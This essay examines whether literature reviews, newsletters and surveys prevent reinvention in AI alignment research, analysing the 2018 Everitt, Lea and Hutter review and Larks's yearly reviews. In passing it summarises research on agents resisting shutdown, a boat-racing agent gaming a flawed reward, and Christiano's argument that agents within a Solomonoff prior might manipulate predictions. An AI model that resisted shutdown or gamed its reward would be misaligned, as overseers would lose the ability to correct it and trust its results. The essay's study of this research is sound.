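# Literature reviews, surveys and newsletters as remedies for reinvention in AI alignment research

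## What reinvention is and what a review could do about it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Some of them run experiments in which they train a model, look for behaviour nobody asked for, and try to remove it. Agent foundations is the part of the field that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers mathematically. Researchers in this area ask how an agent should choose when someone else can predict its choice, which is a question in decision theory. They also ask how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor disproved, a problem called logical uncertainty.

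Philosophers, economists and computer scientists worked on related questions for decades before alignment became a field. Critics have often accused alignment researchers of rediscovering what was already known in those disciplines, and some add that alignment researchers do not build on one another's work either. Several people have tried to organise the field's knowledge through literature reviews, a newsletter, surveys and databases. Whether such summaries could prevent reinvention depends on what reinvention is and on what a reviewer can notice that an author cannot.

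### Why the work appeared on forums

Much alignment research first appeared as posts on public discussion sites, usually without peer review. The main sites are LessWrong, which covers reasoning and AI; the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement; and the Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team built for researchers and launched in October 2018. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote in its launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought a forum could now offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. They counted 50 to 100 members, from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with agent foundations. Nearly three years later, the forum had about two thousand posts from several hundred researchers.

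The founders' rule of thumb was that researchers could post anything they would bring up with a colleague in the lab. This suits unfinished ideas, but it also makes references less likely, since people rarely cite sources in conversation. Before the launch, the founders asked 34 invitees how often they wanted to see each of eight types of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4, and attempts to explain or summarise earlier alignment research scored 3.7. Interesting technical ideas that were clearly unrelated to alignment scored 2.2, or roughly one every three or four months. The founders did not ask about older work from other fields.

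Writers also had reasons to stay away from academic venues. In *An Alignment Journal*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field. They argued that it was needed because foundational work seldom improves a score on an accepted benchmark and so fits badly at machine-learning conferences. The journal's follow-up post added that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and that work on forums rarely gets deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. The journal began inviting its first papers in September 2026, and its scope includes agent foundations.

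For years, then, a writer in agent foundations could publish without review by a referee from economics or logic. Comments came mostly from people who shared the writer's vocabulary and had read the same posts. But refereeing does not solve the problem, because whole groups of researchers publishing in journals can overlook each other's work, as the medical cases below show.

### Reinvention and what people mistake for it

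Reinvention is working out an idea again without knowing or using an earlier published version of it. A precedent is an earlier published result that states the same idea as a later alignment result, or a closely related idea. Two fields seldom state exactly the same thing, so many disputes over reinvention are about how similar the earlier result must be to count as a precedent.

Independent convergence, unlike reinvention, happens when two people reach the same idea at about the same time, before either could have read the other. The history of genetics contains both. Gregor Mendel reported his experiments on peas in 1865 and published them in 1866. *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge* (Bawden, 2004) recounts how biologists largely ignored the paper until the turn of the century, when several of them rediscovered its results almost simultaneously. They were reinventing Mendel's work but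 converging with one another. A good review in 1899 could have pointed all of them to Mendel, but not to one another's unpublished results.

Deliberate restatement is also not reinvention. The author knows the older version and rewrites it for readers who would never open the original, as textbook writers do. The new journal's editors allow for this by not requiring strict novelty and by accepting good "translational and synthesis work". But if the author leaves out the reference, readers cannot tell a restatement from a reinvention.

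That leaves ordinary failure to cite, where the author knew or even used the earlier work but did not mention it. In the post *Alignment Gaps*, an employee of the telecoms company Ericsson matches four alignment topics with academic research on the same problems, and says that authors may be unaware of related research or may leave it out on purpose. So a missing reference is weak evidence of reinvention. A comment in which the author admits to not having known the earlier work, or a later correction, would be better evidence.

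Not every related paper deserves a citation, either. One commenter on *Alignment Gaps* compared some of its complaints to asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited one on mice. The writer replied that an author should at least browse for closely related work and then mention it, argue that it does not apply, or use it and show where it falls short. This standard is sensible but harder to meet than it looks, because browsing "by similar keywords" misses related work that uses different terms.

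According to the same post, authors who ignore established research risk duplicating effort, miss results they could have built on, and deprive earlier researchers of credit. Duplicated effort is probably the least harmful of these, since people usually understand an idea better after working it out themselves. Missing results can do far more harm. By the time an alignment researcher arrives at an idea that economists published thirty years earlier, economists may also have published counterexamples, cases where the idea fails, and two or three fixes. A researcher who finds only the idea has to rediscover all of those too. Lost credit hurts the earlier researchers first, but it also gives academics a reason to distrust the newcomers and stop reading their work.

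Independent rediscovery has one use, which is to confirm a result. If two people start from different assumptions and arrive at the same account of rational choice, each has some evidence that the account is more than a habit of one community. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues argue similarly in an essay for the OECD that when several doctors independently publish case reports of much the same finding, the reports together should point to a real signal. The gain is smaller for a theorem, because a correct proof does not need a second one, although a new proof may generalise better. The second author must also have worked independently, since an idea half remembered from a lecture confirms nothing. And someone has to notice that the two results match before they can use one to confirm the other.

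### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a related problem in 1986 and called it "undiscovered public knowledge". Two sets of papers may together imply a conclusion that nobody has drawn because nobody has read both. Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. One set of papers reported that a fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease. Swanson put the two together and was the first to suggest that fish oil might help. Two years later, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a small controlled trial with 32 patients. Swanson quoted their conclusion in a letter, that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

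Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, defined the pattern precisely. Two literatures are complementary if a reader who considers them together can learn something useful that is not apparent in either alone. They are noninteractive if neither cites the other and other papers seldom or never cite the two together. Swanson and Smalheiser relied on citations because anyone can check the printed record, unlike what a researcher has privately noticed. They blamed specialisation, in which researchers split their fields to keep the reading manageable. The number of possible links between fields then grows much faster than the number of fields. For example, going from twenty specialties to forty raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780.

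In a reinvention, someone draws a conclusion that another literature already contains. Swanson's case was different because nobody had drawn the conclusion about fish oil. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, described a case closer to the worry about alignment, in which the refutation or qualification of a hypothesis is hidden. A forum writer may propose a scheme that a specialist elsewhere showed to be unworkable years before, and the whole forum may go on refining it.

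Why doesn't a search find these things? Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help find complementary literatures in medicine. The user chooses two topics, and the program lists the words that appear in the titles of papers on both, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative words. An expert then judges whether any of the listed words points to a real link. The method works well for fish oil and Raynaud's disease because researchers on both topics used the term "blood viscosity".

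People who reinvent an idea often give it a different name from the one used in earlier work. Someone who coins a term and then searches for it will find only posts by people who have adopted it, and may reasonably conclude that the idea is new. The main complaint in *Alignment Gaps* is that alignment preprints often fail to cite highly relevant peer-reviewed research that does not use alignment terminology. For instance, argumentation researchers had long studied structured debate between artificial agents under the name "dialogue games".

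Medical researchers have partly solved this problem with a shared thesaurus. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes a system that maps the words in titles and abstracts onto a catalogue of more than a million biomedical concepts, so that synonyms are matched to the same concept. Someone moving between an alignment forum and an economics journal has no such thesaurus, and needs some knowledge of both vocabularies to match their terms. Language models can now do part of this translation, but nobody compiling an alignment review in 2018 could count on that.

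A reviewer who has read in both fields can write a single sentence saying that the forum and economists use different terms for the same idea. Once that sentence is in print, an ordinary search for either term will find the connection.

### Connecting and indexing

Only some summaries connect a community's work to work outside it. Inward connection brings academic work to the attention of forum writers, and outward connection brings forum work to the attention of academics, for example by citing a post in a conference paper. Indexing means listing, sorting and summarising a community's own output without relating it to outside work. An index helps readers learn what the community has produced, but it doesn't protect against reinventing something the community has never read.

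Inward connection also has two forms, which are easy to confuse. A reviewer may report current academic work, meaning papers published in the same period as the review, or older literature, meaning academic work published before the alignment idea under discussion, usually in another field and with different vocabulary. Most precedents are in the older literature.

An invented case shows the difference. Suppose an operations researcher published a theorem in 1974 about inspecting machines in a factory. In 2017 a forum writer who has never heard of it posts the same theorem about "watchman agents", on how often one AI system should check another's work when every check takes time. Early in 2018 a robotics group that has read neither proves a version for drones.

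The forum post and the robotics paper are both reinventions of the 1974 paper. The robotics paper may also be a reinvention of the post, which the robotics group could in principle have found. But if the group finished its proof before the post went up, the two results converged independently.

Suppose four people write about the theorem at the end of 2018. The first lists the post under "oversight" with a two-sentence summary, which is indexing. The second links it to the robotics paper, an inward connection to current academic work. This is useful, but forum readers still believe the idea dates from 2017. The third, who has worked in a factory planning department, recognises the theorem and names the 1974 paper, which leads readers to forty years of extensions. The fourth, a roboticist, cites the forum post in a conference paper. Academics learn about the post through this outward connection,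 but forum readers still don't learn about the 1974 paper.

All four wrote after the original post, so none of them could have prevented it. To do that, a reviewer would have had to cover factory inspection before anyone on the forum had a reason to care about it. The third of the four could prevent the next reinvention, in which someone tries to extend the theorem and spends a year on a case that operations researchers settled in 1981.

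### Five questions to ask of a review

The example suggests what to look for in a real review. Five questions do most of the work:

- What does the reviewer admit? A reviewer who admits only work that describes itself as alignment research has excluded most precedents by rule, however carefully they read. The 1974 paper does not mention AI.
- What period does the reviewer cover? Someone who summarises one year's output can catch two groups converging within that year. An older precedent will come up only if the reviewer follows references backwards or remembers it.
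- How does the reviewer sort the entries? Sorting by problem puts two versions of an idea next to each other, where a reader may see that they match. Sorting by organisation is convenient for a donor deciding whom to fund, but it can put the two versions pages apart.
- What does the reviewer cite? A bare mention of another field is worth less than a statement that a particular paper contains the same result, or an explanation of why an apparent precedent does not apply.
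- Who reads the review? Swanson's own ideas are a warning here. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, traced who had taken them up and found significant attention among library and information scientists. Decades later Smalheiser and colleagues reported that biomedical researchers still made limited use of the tools, in part because the people who build them present their work mostly to other informaticians. The physicians who could have tested the hypotheses were at different conferences.

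## The 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter

In 2018, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main general AI conferences, published a survey of alignment research, which gave the field a chance to reach the kind of outside readers Swanson had missed. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wanted to provide "an easily accessible and up-to-date collection of references" on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They hoped to help new researchers enter the field and to give "traditional AI researchers" an overview of its problems and proposed designs.

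All three worked at the Australian National University. Marcus Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computation, but researchers can prove things about it. Hutter, Tom Everitt and others had used it to study safety, for example by asking when such an agent would rewrite its own goals.

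The review has a nine-page version in the IJCAI conference proceedings and an extended version, dated 21 May 2018, which has 33 pages, about thirteen of them references. IJCAI put the review in its survey track, under keywords for reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and for ethical and philosophical issues. An academic browsing the proceedings for either subject could have come across it.

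### An update to a 2014 survey

In 2014 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published an earlier survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, in the journal *Physica Scripta*. They sorted proposals into measures for society to take, external constraints on an AI, and internal designs meant to make an AI safe. Everitt and colleagues called this survey extensive, noted that the field had grown significantly since, and offered their own references as more up to date. Sotala commented on their draft.

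Updating an earlier survey is a sensible way to save work, but it does little to prevent reinvention. Reviewers who start from a four-year-old survey will look hardest at work published since then, and they will probably repeat the survey's omissions. If Sotala and Yampolskiy had overlooked a precedent from the 1970s, reviewers updating their survey would have had no particular reason to look for it.

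The rule for what to include had a similar effect. Everitt and colleagues surveyed literature relevant to the risks of AGI and their prevention. They acknowledged that ideas for safe AGI can't always be clearly separated from other work in AI, and they used that latitude mainly to include recent machine learning. They would have included an old theorem about inspecting factory machines only if one of the three already knew it was relevant.

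Everitt, Lea and Hutter begin with what an AGI would be and why its goals might be almost anything. They then cover forecasts of when one might arrive, list safety problems, discuss possible solutions at greater length, and end with a section on public policy. They sort the solutions by problem, and the main headings are value specification (getting a system to work towards the right goals), reliability, corrigibility (whether a system will let people correct it or shut it down), security, intelligibility and safe learning.

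Sorting by problem works well for corrigibility. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve much once it is off. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways around this:

- Adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to whether someone shuts it down, and so has no reason to interfere.
- Build an agent that acts as if shutdown will certainly not happen, so that it never plans against it.
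- Leave the agent unsure what reward it should pursue, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

Stuart Armstrong at Oxford had worked on the first approach, the ANU group on the second, and a group at Berkeley on the third. Everitt and colleagues report Armstrong's result that the first two are equivalent in a certain sense. A reader of a review sorted by organisation would have found those two in separate sections, under Oxford and ANU, and might never have compared them.

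They also explain why two methods of teaching an agent what people want are similar. In one, the agent infers a person's goals from what the person does. In the other, a person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone who chooses action *a* over action *b* can be taken to prefer the futures that follow from *a*, so the first method also yields preferences, although it relies more heavily on the person acting rationally. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on "revealed preference". Here, Everitt and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on human irrationality, but no economist on choice.

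### The diagram of research agendas

By 2018 several groups had published research agendas, each with its own names for problems. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram with a box for each of nine agendas and connections between related problems. The boxes contain 48 problem names in all, some repeated.

Six boxes summarise published agendas or lists of problems. Two are from MIRI, one on agent foundations and one on machine learning, and the others are from DeepMind, OpenAI and its co-authors, the Future of Life Institute, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Everitt and colleagues inferred the agendas of ANU, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from recent publications.

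Everitt, Lea and Hutter spell out several connections between the groups' terms. MIRI's agent foundations researchers wrote about "error-tolerant" design, a 2015 paper used the word "corrigibility", and DeepMind's researchers studied the related problem of "interruptibility". MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design overlapped with DeepMind's on self-modification, and Berkeley's "explainable decisions" was related to MIRI's "informed oversight". A student who knew one of these terms could now search for the others, much as a medical researcher can with a shared thesaurus. This was worth doing because different names can hide related work even among nine groups that mostly knew of one another.

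The diagram has no boxes for other disciplines, though, such as economics, control engineering or philosophy. The Berkeley agenda comes closest to an outside view, because it came from people mostly interested in building computer systems. Everitt and colleagues remark that its connection to AGI "has all but vanished", but they included it and linked its problems to the rest. Those links bring in somewhat outside work, but the agenda was published in 2017, so they could hardly reveal an old precedent. The boxes also have no dates, so a reader can't tell from them who raised a problem first.

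Agent foundations gets little space in the diagram. The box for MIRI's agenda on the subject contains only "value specification", "error-tolerance" and "reliability". Decision theory appears by name only in the ANU box, and logical uncertainty appears in none. Everitt and colleagues explain elsewhere that reliability includes both, but someone relying on the diagram would not know this. They also list five "less obvious" problems that had received less attention, including those of agents that are physically part of the world they act on and agents that reason about their own computations. None of the five appears by name in the diagram.

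### Counting the references

The extended version's reference list roughly shows where Everitt and colleagues looked. It has 210 entries, including one for the review itself. The counts below include each entry separately, even when two are versions of the same work, and date each entry by the year printed in it. A reprint or late publication date could shift an item by a year or two, but this would hardly change the totals.

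Of the 210 entries, 160 date from 2014 or later, and 134 of those are from 2016 to 2018. Thirty-six date from 2000 to 2013, and 14, about 7 per cent, predate 2000. A small share of old references is common in machine learning, where researchers publish quickly and cite recent results. The figure alone therefore doesn't show neglect of older work, and how the reviewers used the 14 is more informative.

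Seven of them concern the history of AI or the debate over whether machines could surpass people. Four of these, by Hubert Dreyfus, John Lucas, Roger Penrose and John Searle, appear in a single sentence as critics whom the philosopher David Chalmers had answered. The other three are early statements of the idea that machines might improve themselves at an accelerating rate: a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, a 1966 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 report by Vernor Vinge.

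Five of the seven works are cited for a technical idea. Three of these are papers by Ray Solomonoff, from 1964 and 1978, on predicting data by giving more weight to simple explanations. The other two are a 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning and Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy. The last two of the seven are philosophical works, David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* and a 1990 article by Daniel Dennett on memes.

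Hume's book is the oldest entry, and Everitt and colleagues cite it as a kind of precedent for Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. After describing the thesis, they add that Hume had argued, "relatedly", that reason is the slave of passion and that no passion can be rationally derived. That sentence tells readers that a central claim about AI is related to one in eighteenth-century philosophy. They don't discuss how Hume's critics replied, although those replies might bear on Bostrom's claim too.

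Everitt, Lea and Hutter seldom trace a technical argument so far back. One example is the argument that an agent should not want to change its goals, because its future self would then do worse by its present standards. They date this to "at least" Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Steve Omohundro in 2008, allowing for an earlier source without naming one.

Counting by kind requires more judgement. In the table below, "mainstream machine learning" means papers and textbooks whose main purpose is to build, explain, test or survey learning systems, without a particular focus on AGI. It includes work on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a classifier. For informal writing, the category depends on the web address in the entry. No entry appears in more than one row.

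| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | 29 |
| Works with Everitt, Lea or Hutter among the authors, including the review | 14 |
| MIRI technical reports | 5 |
| Essays and tutorials on other personal websites | 5 |
| Posts by Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra on Christiano's blogs | 4 |
| MIRI blog posts | 2 |
| OpenAI blog posts | 2 |
| LessWrong posts | 2 |
| Pages on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas | 1 |

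The other 146 entries are mostly papers and books on AGI, its risks and its ethics, along with policy documents and news articles. Another reader might move a few papers into or out of the first row, but the proportions would change little.

Everitt and colleagues drew more on mainstream machine learning than on informal writing such as forum posts. Their list contains 29 mainstream machine-learning works and 16 informal pieces, only two of which are from LessWrong. But 23 of the 29 date from 2014 or later, so the review connects alignment mostly to current academic work, where an old precedent is unlikely to turn up.

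The count also misses earlier research that readers can find through the surveys on the list. A recent survey adds only one recent entry, even if it covers decades of work. Everitt and colleagues cite at least one such survey, on safe exploration.

### Economics, logical omniscience and safe exploration

Everitt and colleagues cover economics under its own heading in about seventy words. They write that the problem of aligning an AI's goals "has several connections to the economics literature" and name two of them.

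One is Goodhart's law. Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that statistical relationships in monetary data tended to break down once the authorities used them to control the economy. Everitt and colleagues give the looser modern version, that a measure of performance stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A similar problem occurs in AI. Elsewhere, their review describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to race a boat, which learned to go in circles and crash into obstacles because the reward function was subtly wrong. For more detail, Everitt and colleagues refer readers to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the law's forms.

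The other is the principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to act in the employer's interest, but the worker has other interests and the employer can't watch everything. Nobody can write a contract that covers every possible situation, so real contracts have gaps, which courts, customs and common sense help to fill. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's reward function to such an incomplete contract in a 2018 paper. Everitt and colleagues report only that the two had "fleshed out" the connections.

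These few sentences give the economists' term alongside the alignment term, so an AI researcher who had never heard of principal-agent problems could search for them and find a large literature. But Everitt and colleagues don't mention what economists concluded. In 1991, for example, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong incentives for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage may work better. This bears directly on how hard to train an AI on a reward that leaves things out. The reference list contains nothing from the principal-agent literature. Everitt and colleagues also use the economic term "externalities" when they compare an AI's side effects to pollution, without citing an economist.

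The timing was also lucky, because Everitt and colleagues reached older economics mostly through authors who had just read it. Manheim and Garrabrant posted their paper in March 2018, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield posted theirs in April. If Everitt and colleagues had finished in February, Goodhart's paper would have been the only one of the three they could cite.

Rohin Shah (2018) had already highlighted the second of those papers for forum readers in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* on 23 April, a month before the date on the extended review. Shah told readers more about the paper than Everitt and colleagues did, explaining what a principal-agent problem is and what a complete contract would achieve in theory. The review brought the paper to a different audience, academics who read IJCAI papers but not alignment newsletters.

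A reader learns less from their citation of the philosopher Haim Gaifman, which supports only one sentence, that probability theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. To see why it causes trouble, suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so everything that follows from the axioms must have probability 1. This includes the fact that the fiftieth decimal digit of π is 0. A perfectly coherent reasoner is therefore already sure of that digit, though a person who hasn't worked it out would reasonably give 0 a one in ten chance.

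Everitt and colleagues use this same example, betting on the fiftieth digit of π before calculating it, to introduce what they call an "impressive" recent model by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. Yet Gaifman's 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, had described the difficulty and also sketched a way to assign such probabilities. Someone who read only the review would take Gaifman for a source on the problem and MIRI for the source of solutions. Everitt and colleagues cite Gaifman's paper but don't present it as a precedent or compare the two approaches.

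The reference to Javier García and Fernando Fernández is shorter still and probably more useful. It ends a passage on agents that learn by trial and error. During training, a standard agent may make around a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff in a game, and in the real world even one could be unacceptable. Everitt and colleagues describe two recent remedies. In one, a neural network learns from human labels to recognise dangerous actions and overrule the agent. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. In the other, the detector learns from the agent's own catastrophes, which reduces their number but can't eliminate them.

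They then add one sentence saying that García and Fernández had surveyed earlier work on safe exploration. That 2015 survey is 44 pages long and divides the field into methods that change what the agent tries to maximise, for instance by penalising risk, and methods that change how it explores, for instance by giving it outside advice. A student with a new idea for preventing catastrophes during training could check it against the whole survey in an afternoon. The sentence doesn't describe the survey's contents, but unlike the economics passage and the citation of Gaifman, it leads the student to a document organised for this kind of check.

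### Blog posts in a conference paper

Everitt and colleagues also took ideas in the other direction, from blogs into the academic literature. The clearest example is Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose whichever action their overseer would approve of most. Most designs instead give an agent a goal and let it find ways to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues attribute the idea to "a series of blog posts" and report Christiano's argument that such agents would keep many benefits of pursuing goals while avoiding some of the worst pitfalls. They also mention a method Christiano and Cotra described for chaining the agents into a hierarchy so that the person at the top can judge more accurately. They offer no objections and mention no tests of the idea.

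The second example is a 2016 blog post by Christiano about Solomonoff's theory, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of the data and more to simple ones. Christiano argued that some simple explanations describe whole worlds containing intelligent agents. Those agents might realise that someone elsewhere is using the theory to make decisions, and might try to influence its predictions for their own ends. Everitt and colleagues call the argument "somewhat intricate" and summarise it in a sentence. They say it is unclear how much the problem would affect any practical agent, and they compare it to the aggressive memes that Dennett had described. The review cites Dennett's article and all three of Solomonoff's papers only to explain this post, and these four works make up more than a quarter of its pre-2000 references.

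The review connected alignment research to a wider audience by pointing readers of a major conference to arguments that had appeared only on a personal blog. But its selection was narrow, with no posts from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where MIRI researchers had been discussing unfinished work since 2015. Its coverage of agent foundations draws mainly on MIRI's reports and formal papers, which academics could already find and cite.

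The printed version weakened these connections. Everitt and colleagues kept Christiano's two ideas, the economics passage and the references to Gaifman and to García and Fernández in the nine pages, but they cut the reference list to 33 entries and added a footnote pointing to the extended version for the rest. None of the 33 is older than 2005, and none is a blog post. The text cites "Christiano [2014]", "Goodheart, 1975" (misspelling the economist's name) and "Gaifman, 2014" (with the date wrong by ten years), but the list has no entry for any of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on contracts is also missing from the list. Readers could follow the footnote, but a citation index compiled from the printed list would record none of these links.

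Everitt and colleagues also cut their passages on decision theory, moral theory and systems that reason about their own computations, but kept most of the section on public policy. They had only nine pages, and a general audience may well have been more interested in policy. Readers of the proceedings therefore saw even less of agent foundations than readers of the extended version.

### Reception on the forums

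Forum readers received the review politely. One reader of a LessWrong post about it asked how it improved on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, and which problems would suit a thesis. The same reader asked whether anyone had drawn a graph showing which problems researchers had to solve before others. This was a fair question, because the diagram of nine agendas shows that problems are connected but not in what order to tackle them.

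A forum writer who reviewed alignment research each year for donors was glad to see someone else attempt the same task. The writer thought the review was mainly valuable for its one-sentence descriptions of a large number of papers, which academics new to the field could use as a starting point. The writer expected people who already knew the field to learn less, because Everitt and colleagues didn't engage with any of the arguments in depth. This judgement fits the passages on Gaifman and on economics, which give a name and a date but not the argument.

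About two years later, a commenter on the EA Forum said the review was the only one of the field they had seen. They called it "OK" and said it covered a lot of ground, but they noted its age and weren't satisfied with its organisation. They didn't say what arrangement would have been better. The complaint is odd because the review is sorted by problem, although readers do have to get through definitions and forecasts before reaching any technical proposals.

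The donors' reviewer still recommended the paper in 2020 and 2021 to readers who wanted to contribute technically, warning each time that it was "a few years old now". By then, several other overviews were available. None of these readers asked whether economists or philosophers had already solved any of the problems it listed.

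## Larks's yearly literature reviews and charity comparisons, 2016 to 2021

Larks, the donors' reviewer who welcomed Everitt and colleagues' survey, was a forum user with a background in institutional investment. At the end of each year from 2016 to 2021, he posted a long review of the year's research on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to help donors choose between organisations, which nobody else had compared when he began. He likened the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and that of a securities analyst, who assesses companies for investors.

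The reviews were popular. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the 2018 edition first place and $999 in its monthly prize for posts on the EA Forum. By 2021 the reviews covered 23 research organisations, as well as eight funders and support groups. But Larks assessed charities much as a securities analyst assesses companies, mostly to judge whether they would use their next dollar well, and so had little reason to ask who first thought of an idea.

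### How Larks compared organisations

Larks read what each organisation had produced in a year, judged how much that work contributed, and compared it with what the organisation had spent. GiveWell can estimate what a charity spends to add a year of healthy life, but Larks had no comparable unit because nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI.

Larks then estimated how urgently each organisation needed money by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its budget for the next year. For example, Ought, a San Francisco group studying how to break hard questions into easier ones, had $3.8 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $2 million in 2022, so it had about 1.9 years of reserves. AI Impacts, a small group that works on forecasting, had about half a year. He was sceptical of charities that wanted to hold much more than 18 months of reserves.

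He also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have done the same work anyway. MIRI did very well on this test, because in 2016 Larks thought it unlikely that anyone who wasn't worried about AI would produce its work on agent foundations. But a donor should also want to know whether someone had already done the work, which the test didn't cover. If an economist published a theorem in 1985, paying someone to prove it again in 2016 buys much less than it seems to, even if nobody else in 2016 would have done so.

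Larks gave most of the credit for a joint paper to the first author's organisation, and when an author belonged to both a university and a safety organisation, he credited the safety organisation. He admitted that this method counted outside co-authors against an organisation, although working with them might help the field expand. An organisation that wrote papers with economists, for example, would have looked slightly less productive for its money.

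### From published papers to tagged posts

The first edition concentrated on published articles at the expense of blog posts. This mattered most for agent foundations, because MIRI's researchers did much of their work in posts. In 2017 MIRI pointed Larks to several posts on its research forum as some of its main achievements of the year. In these posts, researchers posed and then solved a problem about agents that can form stable models of one another. Larks found the work interesting but wouldn't give credit for it until someone wrote it up as a paper. He accepted that academic publishing was inefficient, but thought outsiders would find the work very hard to evaluate without a paper. He added that readers who disagreed with this rule would think MIRI much more productive than he did.

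He relaxed the rule the following year. The 2018 edition reviewed several series of posts, including one in which Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski explained the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. But by then MIRI had announced that it would keep most new results internal by default. Larks called this "very awkward". He could see why dangerous results might need to stay secret, but a group that had found nothing could give the same explanation. Secrecy also removes a protection against reinvention, because outsiders can't point out precedents for work they haven't seen.

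In 2019 Larks began giving each paper a tag, such as "Decision_Theory" or "Forecasting". There were 19 tags that year and 21 in 2021. He chose them informally and advised readers to search for more than one. The tags partly made up for the arrangement of the reviews by organisation, which separated papers on the same topic. For example, the five entries tagged "AgentFoundations" in the 2021 edition are spread across the sections on Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, MIRI, AI Impacts and "other research", but a reader could find them all with a word search.

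### What the 2021 source list contains

The 2021 edition covers work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Its source list has 118 entries for 117 works, because one paper appears twice. By the list's dates, 108 works are from 2021, seven from December 2020, one from February 2020 and one from November 2019. Everitt and colleagues' reference list goes back to Hume, while the oldest work on Larks's list was two years old.

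The table below sorts the 117 works by where their links lead.

| Where the link leads | Works |
|---|---|
| Research organisations' own websites | 45 |
| Preprint servers and other paper repositories | 33 |
| The Alignment Forum (12), LessWrong (5) and the EA Forum (4) | 21 |
| Journals and conference proceedings | 10 |
| Other sites, such as personal pages, a bookseller and a podcast | 8 |

The table understates how much of the work was peer reviewed, because some of the preprints and reports also appeared at conferences or in journals. Even so, forum posts make up 18 per cent of the list, a large change from the 2016 policy and a far larger share than in Everitt and colleagues' references.

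The list also leaves out works that Larks mentioned only in passing. In his entry on a paper by Garrabrant, for instance, Larks explains that the paper offers an alternative to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's way of representing causes with diagrams of arrows. Pearl's work goes back to the 1980s, so this entry did lead readers to older literature, although no work by Pearl is on the list.

A twelve-month window makes sense for advice to donors. Larks praised MIRI's work on logical uncertainty in 2016, and in 2017 he declined to credit MIRI for it again. He likewise had no reason to include a paper from 1974, because donors could not have learned from it what an organisation had done with its money in 2021.

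But a reviewer who reads one year at a time can easily mistake an old idea for a new one. In 2021 Larks described a paper by Vael Gates and colleagues about inferring how strongly people prefer something from how long they take to respond, and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had proposed using this information before. *Revealed strength of preference*, by Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich, had covered inferring preferences from response times in 2019. Psychologists had studied the relation between preference and decision time for decades before that.

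Larks's short summaries sometimes left out older work that a paper discussed. In 2016 he reviewed a paper by Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers on the "grain of truth problem". The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players who learn rationally will come to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability, the grain of truth, to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a large class of players who all meet this condition, because a player who can predict everyone in the class tends to be too complex to belong to it. Leike and colleagues found such a class. Larks called the mathematics impressive and explained why AI systems would need to reason about one another, but he didn't say that the problem came from game theory.

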